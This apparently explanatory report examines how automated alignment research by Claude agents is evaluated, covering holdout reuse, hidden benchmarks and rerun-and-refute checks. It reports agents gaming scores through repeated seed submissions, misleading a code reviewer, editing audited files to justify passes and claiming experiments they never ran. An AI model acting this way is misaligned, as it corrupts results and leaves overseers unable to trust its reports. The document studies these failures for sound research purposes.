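The researchers' tests included out-of-distribution data, meaning data from different sources than the training data. For instance, they trained models on one collection of maths problems and also tested them on problems from a well-known competition. A method that exploits a quirk of its training data would normally fail such a test. But on maths and code, some high-scoring methods passed even though they relied on patterns in how the datasets were built, probably because the out-of-distribution data contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents'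 ideas on entirely new datasets, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner did in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026).

The hardest test used Anthropic's own training system on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report, it was the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results "vanished in production". This is an overstatement, because neither Anthropic account gives a Sonnet 4 result for the method that scored 0.97, and a gain within the noise could still be real.

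Wen and colleagues think the method failed because Sonnet's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They had only asked the model to answer "A" or "B" immediately, and they suspect letting it reason first would have worked better. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because the second method had failed on code for a similar reason. There is still no evidence that any of the agents' methods improves a production model.

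### How a reused holdout wears out

How quickly repeated use spoils a holdout depends largely on whether the analyst learns from the scores. Someone who answers a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions at random has a true accuracy of 50%. They could submit many random answer sheets and report the best one. Or they could keep every sheet that scored above 50% and answer each question by majority vote among those sheets, a trick that Blum and Hardt (2015) analyse in *The Ladder*.

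| Random sheets submitted | Score of the best sheet | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 52.2% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71% |

Each sheet that is kept agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small agreements. On new questions it would score 50%. With *k* submissions and *n* questions, the error grows roughly in proportion to

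$$\sqrt{k/n}$$

so four times as many submissions double it. The error from simply picking the best sheet grows much more slowly, in proportion to $\sqrt{\log k/n}$.

An analyst can overfit to even a large holdout without meaning to. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 random variables, random labels and a holdout of 10,000 examples. The analyst kept the variables that were related to the label in the same direction in both the training data and the holdout, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its measured accuracy was above 63% on both datasets, but its true accuracy was 50%.

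Their Thresholdout algorithm prevented this by revealing the holdout score, with added noise, only when it differed from the training score by more than about 4 percentage points. Each such difference counts toward a fixed limit, and the algorithm stops answering once the limit is reached. An analyst who rarely overfits can therefore ask a huge number of questions. *The Generic Holdout* compares how many questions a dataset of *n* examples can support. The number grows exponentially with *n* if the analyst fixes all the questions in advance. If each question depends on earlier answers, the number grows only in proportion to *n*, or to $n^2$ with a reusable holdout such as Thresholdout.

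Blum and Hardt designed their own algorithm, the Ladder, for public competitions. It works as follows:

1. Score the new submission privately.
2. If it beats the previous best by a clear margin, publish the new score, rounded.
3. Otherwise, repeat the previous best score.

This defeats the majority vote because the participant no longer learns which sheets were slightly better than average. Among 1,000 random sheets, only about seven would set a new record even without the required margin, so there is little to combine. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error is at most proportional to

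$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

whatever the participants do. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises this limit by only 26%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error from the majority vote can grow about 32-fold, until it reaches the maximum possible.

Rerunning a real Kaggle competition with the Ladder, using 1,785 submissions, gave almost the same ranking. The original competition had little overfitting, so this result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition, but not that this one needed it.

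### Why popular benchmarks held up

These results show what can go wrong, but ordinary research seems to do much better. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had used for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, which looks like overfitting.

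But the models kept almost the same order, and the better ones lost less. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the weaker ones fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to 1.7 extra points on the new one. If researchers had been fitting the old test set, the later models' advantage should have shrunk on the new one.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from correctly labelled images, varying how readily people had matched the images to their labels. Average accuracy differed by 14 points between the versions. The study doesn't rule out that reusing the old test inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

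Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of harder images because they usually split one test set at random into a public and a private part. Participants see their public scores during the competition, and the private scores decide the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores across 120 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Even with up to 35,000 submissions, any overfitting among the top entries usually raised public scores by less than 1 percentage point. The main exceptions were competitions whose test sets were very small (one had only 90 public examples) or whose public and private parts differed systematically. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a test set of at least 10,000 examples and doubt that limiting its reuse makes results much more reliable.

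One possible explanation is that people behave as if they were using the Ladder. Blum and Hardt point out that an analyst who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the old one learns little about the test set. Another possible explanation is that successful methods are simple. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with Claude agents on eight machine learning tasks. One agent developed a model using validation scores, and a second summarised its method in at most 32 tokens. A third agent, given only this summary and the training data, mostly matched the original performance. Such a short summary can hold little accidental detail about the validation set.

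Bertran and colleagues also tried telling the agents only whether each new model was the best so far, instead of giving them numerical scores. The agents did as well or better. This suggests that the scoring server in studies like Anthropic's could reveal far less without slowing the research.

The agents did overfit when they had direct access to the validation data and were told to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation result was more than 10% better than their result on untouched data. These gains disappeared when a new agent tried to reproduce them from a short summary. Researchers could test the 0.97 method the same way by giving its description, without the code or the chosen seeds, to an agent with no access to the scoring server.

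### Why limiting submissions did not stop the gaming

Anthropic's agents fell between these two cases, because they couldn't see the test labels but could make any number of submissions for scoring. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared. Wen and colleagues don't say how much each limit reduced the inflation of the scores, which matters more than whether the agents kept trying to hack them.

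Arcadia Impact reports similar behaviour in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a LessWrong post about teams of four to six Claude agents that submitted a couple of hundred results per run. One agent decided that its score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row. In a writing task with a noisy AI judge, the text had barely changed after about 150 submissions. The agents largely ignored a request to go back to real research; that request conflicted with their original instruction to maximise the score.

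A commenter on the post limited Claude Fable to 20 submissions on an image-processing task. The instructions said that the real goal was a separate, hidden test, but the agent still spent its last 13 submissions trying random seeds. Kaggle participants have a strong reason not to do this, since the private scores decide the prize, and this agent had been given the same reason. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that the good record of human competitions may not carry over to agents.

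A limit on submissions also does little against seed selection, because the winner's curse grows slowly with the number of tries. Cutting 1,000 submissions to ten removes only about half of it. The same cut would reduce the error from a majority vote by about 90%, so a limit works much better against agents that combine information from many scores. A larger test set and reruns with new seeds are more useful against seed selection.

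Neither a limit nor the Ladder would catch a method that exploits how a dataset was built. The pattern it exploits also appears in new data from the same source, so the method would pass even a fresh holdout from that source. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that differences between datasets are a bigger problem than test reuse. The drop from 0.97 on chat to 0.47 on code may therefore have little to do with overfitting to the chat test. A final set of chat questions, scored only once, would have separated overfitting from the effect of changing datasets, but Wen and colleagues don't report one.

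## Claude agents tested on benchmarks they never saw

Anthropic's next study of automated alignment researchers, from August 2026, included several checks that the April experiment lacked. Chen and colleagues asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures in small open-weight models. The agents proposed 1,601 training methods. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, and also improved results on benchmarks the agents never saw. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but Chen and colleagues later dropped "Reliably" from the title and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

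### How the search worked

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeated the same cycle:

1. Read a survey of earlier research and the team's leaderboard, then choose a method.
2. Write a short paper that describes the method but contains no results.
3. Submit the code to a reviewing agent.
4. If the reviewer approves the code, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
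5. Send the trained model to a separate program, which scores it on three to five benchmarks.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Methods proposed | Gap closed by the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 162 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 149 | 79% |
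| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 150 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 169 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 125 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 200 | 40% |
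| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 177 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 216 | 26% |

On a single benchmark, the share of the gap closed (*c*) is similar to the PGR in the April study, but the gap is the difference between the original model's score and a perfect score. A model that improves from 50% to 80% has closed 60% of the gap.

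The agents in the April study submitted predictions, but these agents had to submit a trained model, which makes it much harder to infer the correct answers from many scores.

### The error each safeguard targets

An agent that optimises one benchmark may find a method that only exploits that benchmark's quirks. Chen and colleagues therefore scored each method by the geometric mean of the gaps it closed on *n* benchmarks:

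$$(c_1c_2\cdots c_n)^{1/n}$$

If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is 20%. If the method fails to improve performance on even one benchmark, the score is zero.

They also tested what happens without this safeguard. One team of agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 71% of its gap. The winning method closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third. Three more teams each optimised one jailbreak benchmark. Each team's winning method did better on its own benchmark but changed the average score on three others by at most 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some methods raised the score by making the model refuse more. In the most extreme case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, below the required 58%.

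Chen and colleagues conclude that optimising one benchmark does not produce a method that generalises. However, one of their charts shows that the winning method in the prompt-injection experiment also closed 69% of the gap on InjecAgent, the benchmark they had reserved as the hidden test for prompt injection. This method failed on two of the four benchmarks but would have passed the hidden test, which suggests that passing it is fairly weak evidence that a method generalises.

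Each failure had such a hidden benchmark, to check whether the gains carry over to different data. The agents knew it existed, but they couldn't open it and never received a score from it. Withholding the scores matters as much as blocking access. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which agents did receive held-out scores, and one of them dismissed the public metric as uninformative and optimised the held-out one directly.

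Some hidden benchmarks were more similar than others to the ones the agents had optimised on. The one for hallucination came from a separate dataset. For power seeking, the agents had optimised on one set of text-adventure games, and the hidden test used other games from the same collection. A method that exploits how the games were written could pass both. The hidden benchmarks are also public, so Claude may have seen them in training, although the agents weren't told which ones the researchers would use.

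The short papers serve as preregistration. The system freezes each one before the agent sees the method's result and later posts it with the score, so the agent can't change its account of the method to suit the result. The papers also show exactly how many methods were tried. However, an agent writes its hundredth paper after seeing the scores of earlier methods, and the papers make no numerical prediction that the result could contradict. Preregistering 150 attempts also doesn't reduce the winner's curse, just as specifying AID's splits in advance didn't make its search smaller.

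To prevent shortcuts, a code reviewer rejects any method that trains on benchmark data or on answers from Claude or another stronger model, since an agent could otherwise teach the small model to imitate Claude. A second reviewer checks that the code matches the paper, and any later edit needs new approval. The main reviewer is also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may miss the same problems as the agents.

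A capability check is meant to reject methods that make a model safer but less useful. A method fails only if the 95% confidence interval for its score on a test of knowledge, maths or instruction-following lies entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method can lower a score by about 11 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but a drop in all ten suggests that the methods do make models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues first wrote that the methods preserve general capability, then changed this to "largely" preserve it. Anthropic still describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

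The last check is Petri, an auditing program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents a scenario and tries to provoke the bad behaviour over one, three or five turns of conversation. It is also the judge, and rates the worst thing the tested model did from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. This can expose a method that works only on benchmark-style questions.

### What carried over to new data

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods made no difference there and the ten results were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,000. The gains also persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, some of them from a different developer. For example, the agents developed the power-seeking method on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and it also worked on a 14-billion-parameter Phi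 model. In the Petri audits, the trained models behaved better than the originals in almost every comparison.

The researchers also used the hidden benchmark to select methods. They took the top three methods on each leaderboard and chose the one with the best hidden score to audit with Petri and try on larger models. Chen and colleagues point out that, for this choice, the hidden benchmark was a validation set and Petri was the test. The hidden scores of the chosen methods are therefore slightly too high. On 200 questions, the best of three equally good methods scores about 3 points above its true accuracy. This selection doesn't affect the ten-out-of-ten result, which uses the top method on each leaderboard.

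Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard for two of the failures:

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile (near the bottom) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winning method had a higher benchmark score than the median one but was no safer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may no longer provide useful information, that small models may have reached their limit, or that the returns may be steady but too small to detect with four methods per failure. Another possible explanation is that part of the winner's benchmark lead was luck.

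### How much of the best score is luck

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upwards, but they don't estimate the bias. Suppose a team uses three benchmarks with 200 questions each, which is about the average size. The original model gets 50% right on each, and 150 equally good methods all raise this to 80%:

1. The standard deviation of each benchmark score is 2.8 percentage points.
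2. The gap to a perfect score is 50 points, so the standard deviation of the share closed is twice as large, at 5.7 points.
3. Combining three benchmarks reduces it to 3.3 points.
4. The best of 150 scores is on average about 2.6 standard deviations too high, or 8.5 points.

A method that really closes 60% of the gap would therefore appear to close almost 69%. This is close to a worst case. If half of the variation in scores is real, the bias is about 6 points.

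The overall score is a geometric mean, which can magnify luck when one benchmark has hardly improved. The winning sycophancy method closed 68% and 33% of the gap on two benchmarks. Its overall score was 26%, so it must have closed only about 8% on the third. If the original model got half of the third benchmark's questions right, 8% of the gap is 4 points of accuracy, and 2 more points gained by luck would raise the overall score to 30%.

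The sycophancy search may also have been close to the worst case, in which many methods are equally good, because 98% of its methods used the same basic technique of training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

Even so, luck can't explain most of the gains. In a separate sycophancy experiment, the agents could train the model only by having it imitate example answers. They tried more than 150 methods and never closed more than 4.5% of the gap. If a long search could produce 20 points from noise, it should have done so there too. However, a method that fails one benchmark scores zero, which makes lucky scores rarer when methods barely work.

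Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average across several runs, so the 82% didn't come from one lucky run. But averaging doesn't remove the winner's curse if it uses each run's best score. Rescoring the winners on new questions from the same benchmarks would measure the bias.

### When the agents optimised the audit

Petri was an independent test of the methods developed on small models. In three further experiments, the agents optimised the Petri score itself.

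Two of these used much larger open-weight models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once. Each submission's score was the share of the ten behaviours that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of the gaps closed on the improved ones. The best accepted submissions scored 21.6% for GLM and 38.7% for Qwen.

A model can look safer in an audit by refusing more requests, so the researchers rejected any submission that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model. One rejected GLM submission had scored 48%. The GLM winner only just passed, with the lower end of its confidence interval exactly at the limit of 1.024. The Qwen winner was almost as close, at 1.004 against a limit of 1.005. One would expect narrow passes like these from a search through hundreds of submissions. If refusing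 more raises the score, the highest scorer that passes will often be one that refuses slightly too much but got a lucky measurement. Selection can therefore weaken a pass-or-fail check as well as inflate a score.

In the third experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset closed 65% of the safety gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The two figures are not equivalent, because the 65% is the best of many attempts on the measure the agent was trying to raise, and the early version had already received some alignment training. A different audit might show a larger difference between the model trained on the agent's data and the released one.

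Anthropic calls the agent's dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The dataset has about 2,400 examples aimed at ten failures, while the production procedure has to shape the model's behaviour much more broadly. Chen and colleagues are more careful and say the result does not directly apply to overall alignment.

### Reruns in the hope of a lucky score

After the main runs, a monitor read the agents' transcripts and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of the 39 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a higher score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases the agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three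 on its leaderboard, and none won.

The true rate could be higher, because Chen and colleagues don't report how much cheating the monitor misses. An identical resubmission is easy to recognise, but an agent can also get another noisy score for essentially the same method by changing one unimportant setting, which can look like ordinary research. Excluding the 26 reruns also does little to reduce the winner's curse, because all the other methods on the leaderboard had noisy scores too.

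### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research. These people could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher.

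The human researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The scoring added to the disadvantage, because an idea that improved two benchmarks but narrowly missed on a third scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

In its summary, Anthropic compares the agents, which closed 85% of the deception gap, with humans, who closed 20%. The 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that this proposal closed about 68% of the gap.

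The agents took 9.7 hours to beat the best of six untested human ideas on deception. At their average pace, they would have tried about 30 methods by then, all worse than that idea. Their advantage on this failure therefore seems to come from testing and revising rather than from better first ideas. Starting from a human idea didn't help them, since 30 runs that started from one ended with scores similar to those of 30 runs that didn't.

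### Whether a benchmark can replace judgement

Three months before the study, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, had argued that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their argument runs as follows:

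1. Some research tasks have clear answers, such as whether a proof is correct. Others depend on judgement, and on some of those human judgement is systematically wrong.
2. Alignment has many tasks of this kind, because nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply.
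3. Training on human feedback teaches agents to produce work that people approve of. The errors that remain will tend to be ones that people don't notice.
4. In most sciences, later experiments reveal such errors. In alignment, the first clear sign could be a deployed model causing serious harm.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn about combining results that share a weakness. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Ten papers each report a reassuring result, which was certain to appear if the model is not scheming and had a 50% chance of appearing if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, the results would look reassuring whether or not the model is scheming.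 The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, roughly 100 times higher, though no paper misreported its results. Shared weaknesses like this are more likely when the agents have the same weights and training data.

Chen and colleagues answer that their task is safer to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". This is a good answer if the question is whether a method raised a score. But people chose the benchmarks, language models grade some of them, and someone still has to judge whether a higher score means a safer model. Bowkis and colleagues worry about that last judgement.

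Chen and colleagues distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that lies because it was told to, and note that a fix for one may not work for the other. They deliberately chose a hidden benchmark that tests the same kind of lying as the benchmarks the agents optimised. A method could therefore pass every deception test in the study and have no effect on the other kind of lying. A commenter on *automated alignment is harder than you think*, the LessWrong post about the paper, makes a similar point with aircraft that flew into the ground while their autopilots followed their specifications exactly. Testing on more withheld data would not have shown that the specifications were incomplete.

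The two groups disagree less than they appear to in this exchange. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Anthropic had already concluded from the April study that the main bottleneck is designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

Agents may be able to help with that too. In Arcadia Impact's most successful run, the agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that later training would not remove it. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then built harder tests and used them to improve their methods. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to design more of the metrics in future, and warn that a flaw in such a metric would affect all the research that optimises it.

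## Checking agents' research by rerunning it and trying to refute it

A benchmark score can't show whether an agent's report matches what the agent did, or whether its explanation of a result is right. An outside checker can rerun the agent's code, which mainly exposes claims that the code doesn't support. The checker can also design new experiments that the finding should fail if it is false. Another option, which takes more work, is to give agents a question that experts have studied but not yet published on, and have those experts grade the work.

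### Rerunning the experiments

MechEvalAgent is a team of Claude Code agents that audits interpretability projects using a checklist of 23 pass-or-fail items. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe how it examines a project's plan, code, data and report:

1. Coherence: compare the plan, code, results and report, and check whether the conclusions follow from the results.
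2. Reproducibility: run the code and look for errors. Then have the same model, in a fresh session, repeat the experiments without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. The new results must be within 5% of the originals.
3. Generalisation: test the finding on another model and on new examples, with up to three attempts to find suitable ones.

Bai and colleagues tried this kind of checking on 30 research projects. In ten, an agent had replicated a published result, and in another ten, an agent had studied an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. Human researchers had written the last ten.

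One agent reported that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit for the indirect-object task. Its own test showed that the circuit alone reproduced −4.2% of the full model's performance, so the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. Another agent calculated a key metric on only the first 20 examples, although the instructions required the full dataset. MechEvalAgent used the full dataset and got a result more than 8% different. The human judges had missed this.

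In a 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan, one of the developers, also described agents that claimed to have run ablation studies, which remove a component to see whether it matters, when their code contained none. One agent "validated" a circuit by checking only that each component was on the list it had started with.

Three human experts also checked the projects, using the same checklist. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures they found, plus 51 others (the paper's charts imply 68). It agreed with them on more than 80% of items, but high agreement was easy to reach because most items passed. An evaluator that passed everything would have disagreed with the experts on 87 items, compared with 71 for MechEvalAgent (the 20 failures it missed and the 51 it added). MechEvalAgent's value therefore depends on whether the added failures are real.

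Some of the failures MechEvalAgent added are clearly real, since anyone can open the code and see that it stops after 20 examples. The experts also rated MechEvalAgent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but they were among the paper's authors, and only one of them checked each project. Other added failures are subjective. MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed on whether code was redundant in only 30 to 40% of projects, so that item accounts for about 20 disagreements. The scoring rule also adds failures, because an item counted as failed if it failed in any of three runs. With a majority vote, agreement rose to 89%.

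MechEvalAgent also erred by being too lenient. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter prompts nearly stopped the edits, but it still occasionally altered code that it was supposed to copy exactly. When the checklist was ambiguous, it tended to give a pass. It also missed some errors of interpretation. For example, one agent reported a neuron's effect as an average over several tasks when the number came from a single translation task, and only the human judges noticed.

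The generalisation test is lenient, and none of the 20 agent-written projects failed it. A finding passes if the evaluator gets one confirming example in three attempts. A false finding with a 30% chance of seeming to hold on each attempt would have a 66% chance of passing.

Rerunning the code isn't enough to detect data dredging, because a circuit that scored best out of 100 by luck will get the same score again on the same prompts. Comparing the plan with the code can reveal that the agent replaced a method without saying so, but the checklist has no item for how many analyses the agent tried. It does include an item for a measure of uncertainty in the main results, which none of the 20 agent-written projects provided.

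### Trying to break the finding

Fa and Culjak argue that agents should mainly look for ways a claim could fail, because an experiment that could show the claim is wrong can rule out explanations. Scientists have long known this, but a serious attempt at refutation took time they could spend writing the next paper. Agents can try to refute a claim as easily as they can run any other analysis, so researchers have less excuse for leaving this step out. Fa and Culjak want every result to come with the best attempt to refute it. They suggest that journals require a runnable version of each analysis and encourage reviewers to use agents to look for flaws in it.

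The argument that new experiments take few resources is weaker in medicine, where they may need patients, than in interpretability, where they may need only new prompts.

Suppose an agent searches 16,384 features for one that represents lying. It reports a feature that is active on 35 of 50 lies and 15 of 50 true statements. For a feature chosen in advance, the p-value would be below 0.0001. But if every feature were active on a random half of the statements, the best of the 16,384 would do about this well. A refuter could run three tests:

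1. Fresh prompts: write 50 new lies and 50 new true statements. A lucky feature would be active on about 25 of each. Suppose this one is active on 34 lies and 16 true statements, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation.
2. A rival explanation: look for another difference between the two groups. Suppose most of the lies are denials, such as "I never saw the email". The refuter then writes lies and true statements with and without denials.
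3. A null model: repeat the whole search on a network with random weights, and see whether its best feature does equally well.

The second test might give these results:

| | Denials | Other statements |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | active on 20 of 25 | active on 8 of 25 |
| True statements | active on 19 of 25 | active on 7 of 25 |

The feature responds to denials and hardly to lying. The fresh prompts seemed to confirm the claim because most of the new lies were also denials. Comparison with the null model would probably cast doubt on the claim too, since a random network can have a feature for a single word such as "never".

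### When the refuter dredges

A refuter can also keep testing until something fails. If a true finding passes each test 95% of the time, it will fail at least one of 20 independent tests 64% of the time. Small samples make false refutations more likely. Suppose a feature is active on 70% of lies and 30% of true statements. A test at the 5% level with 10 of each would miss the difference more than half the time, while one with 50 of each would miss it about 1% of the time. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* likewise notes that a failed replication of a laboratory experiment may be a false negative.

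In Fa and Culjak's vitamin D experiment, the agent assigned to find no link with depression was in effect a refuter. Its instructions included a suggestion to restrict the sample and an order to try another analysis if a correlation appeared. Its margin of error was more than twice as wide as the other agent's, so its null result is weak evidence against the link.

AI reviewers also raise objections that are wrong. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who checked AI reviews of papers from Nature journals listed five cases of misquoted or invented text. In one, the AI reviewer misquoted the author and then called the author's claims incorrect.

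The refuter needs the same remedies as the original search. It should say in advance what would count as a failure, use enough data, and report the tests that the finding passed. *AIGS* (2024), an early system for automated research, caps the number of ablation experiments for each claim and repeats each experiment several times.

Refutation tests also need protection against the opposite error, which is accepting a false claim because it passed one of many tests. Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, an agent system from *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025). It derives consequences from a hypothesis and tests them one after another. It turns each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. A common conversion is

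$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

The agent multiplies the e-values from successive tests. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25 convert to e-values of 5, 2.5 and 1, whose product is 12.5. To keep false positives at 5%, the agent accepts the hypothesis only if the product reaches 20. If there is no real effect, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many tests the agent runs. The agent must count every test, because leaving out a disappointing one would inflate the product.

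This guarantee requires each p-value to be valid given what the agent has already seen. Reusing the same data can break that condition, and POPPER so far works only with existing databases. In interpretability, an agent could meet the condition by writing new prompts for every test.

### Blind spots that author and checker share

A checker may miss an error because it would have made the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would share some of these errors too. But more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

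Using another company's model as the checker is therefore only a partial solution. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. At a correlation of 0.78, averaging three models is only slightly better than using one. Correlations between forecasting errors overstate the problem, however, because an unexpected event makes even good forecasters wrong in the same direction.

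*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether two reviews catch more errors when they come from different models. Claude wrote the test material, 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, in which 150 errors were planted. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 43% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. The automatic scoring may also have undercounted the errors Claude found, because it matched reviews to a Korean answer key and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

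Tan said in his talk that his team didn't know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself, and planting errors also helps with that problem. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI reviewer found 71 of them. Running the same model three times found no more, but pooling all the systems raised the total to 93. The best reviewer made 512 comments in all, and Litvak did not measure how many of the reviewers' other objections were false.

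All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Litvak had deleted the preregistration information from one paper, along with the authors' statement that they had reported all measures and exclusions. Readers can't rule out p-hacking without these details, but no reviewer asked about them. This is a serious gap when checking agents' research, because *Autonomous Research Agents* lists preregistration and disclosure of every test among the steps that current systems most often leave out. A reviewer checklist could easily include questions about both.

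Shared blind spots do less harm when the refuter runs an experiment, because a feature's activity on new prompts doesn't depend on what the refuter believes. But the refuter still chooses the prompts. In the lying example, a refuter that hadn't noticed the denials would never have run the decisive test. MechEvalAgent has a similar weakness, because the model that repeats an experiment may misread the plan in the same way the first model did.

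### Questions with unpublished answers

Researchers at Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere used human experts to check whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, first released in July 2026, they gave agents the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't have memorised the answers. One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect, without knowing the correct answers, that a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

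Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 in model credits and additional computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading AI conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 ("Reject") and the other got a 1 ("Strong Reject").

The personality agent picked five traits by hand. It trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called this measure potentially circular, because such training could raise the count of typical words without giving much control over personality. The other agent tested a few signals inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "proof by example". The detector that the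 agent recommended instead closely resembled existing ones. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

The agents dropped promising ideas after small tests and presented the failures as findings, which is almost the opposite of data dredging. A refuter that uses too few prompts makes much the same error. The study also found five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five.

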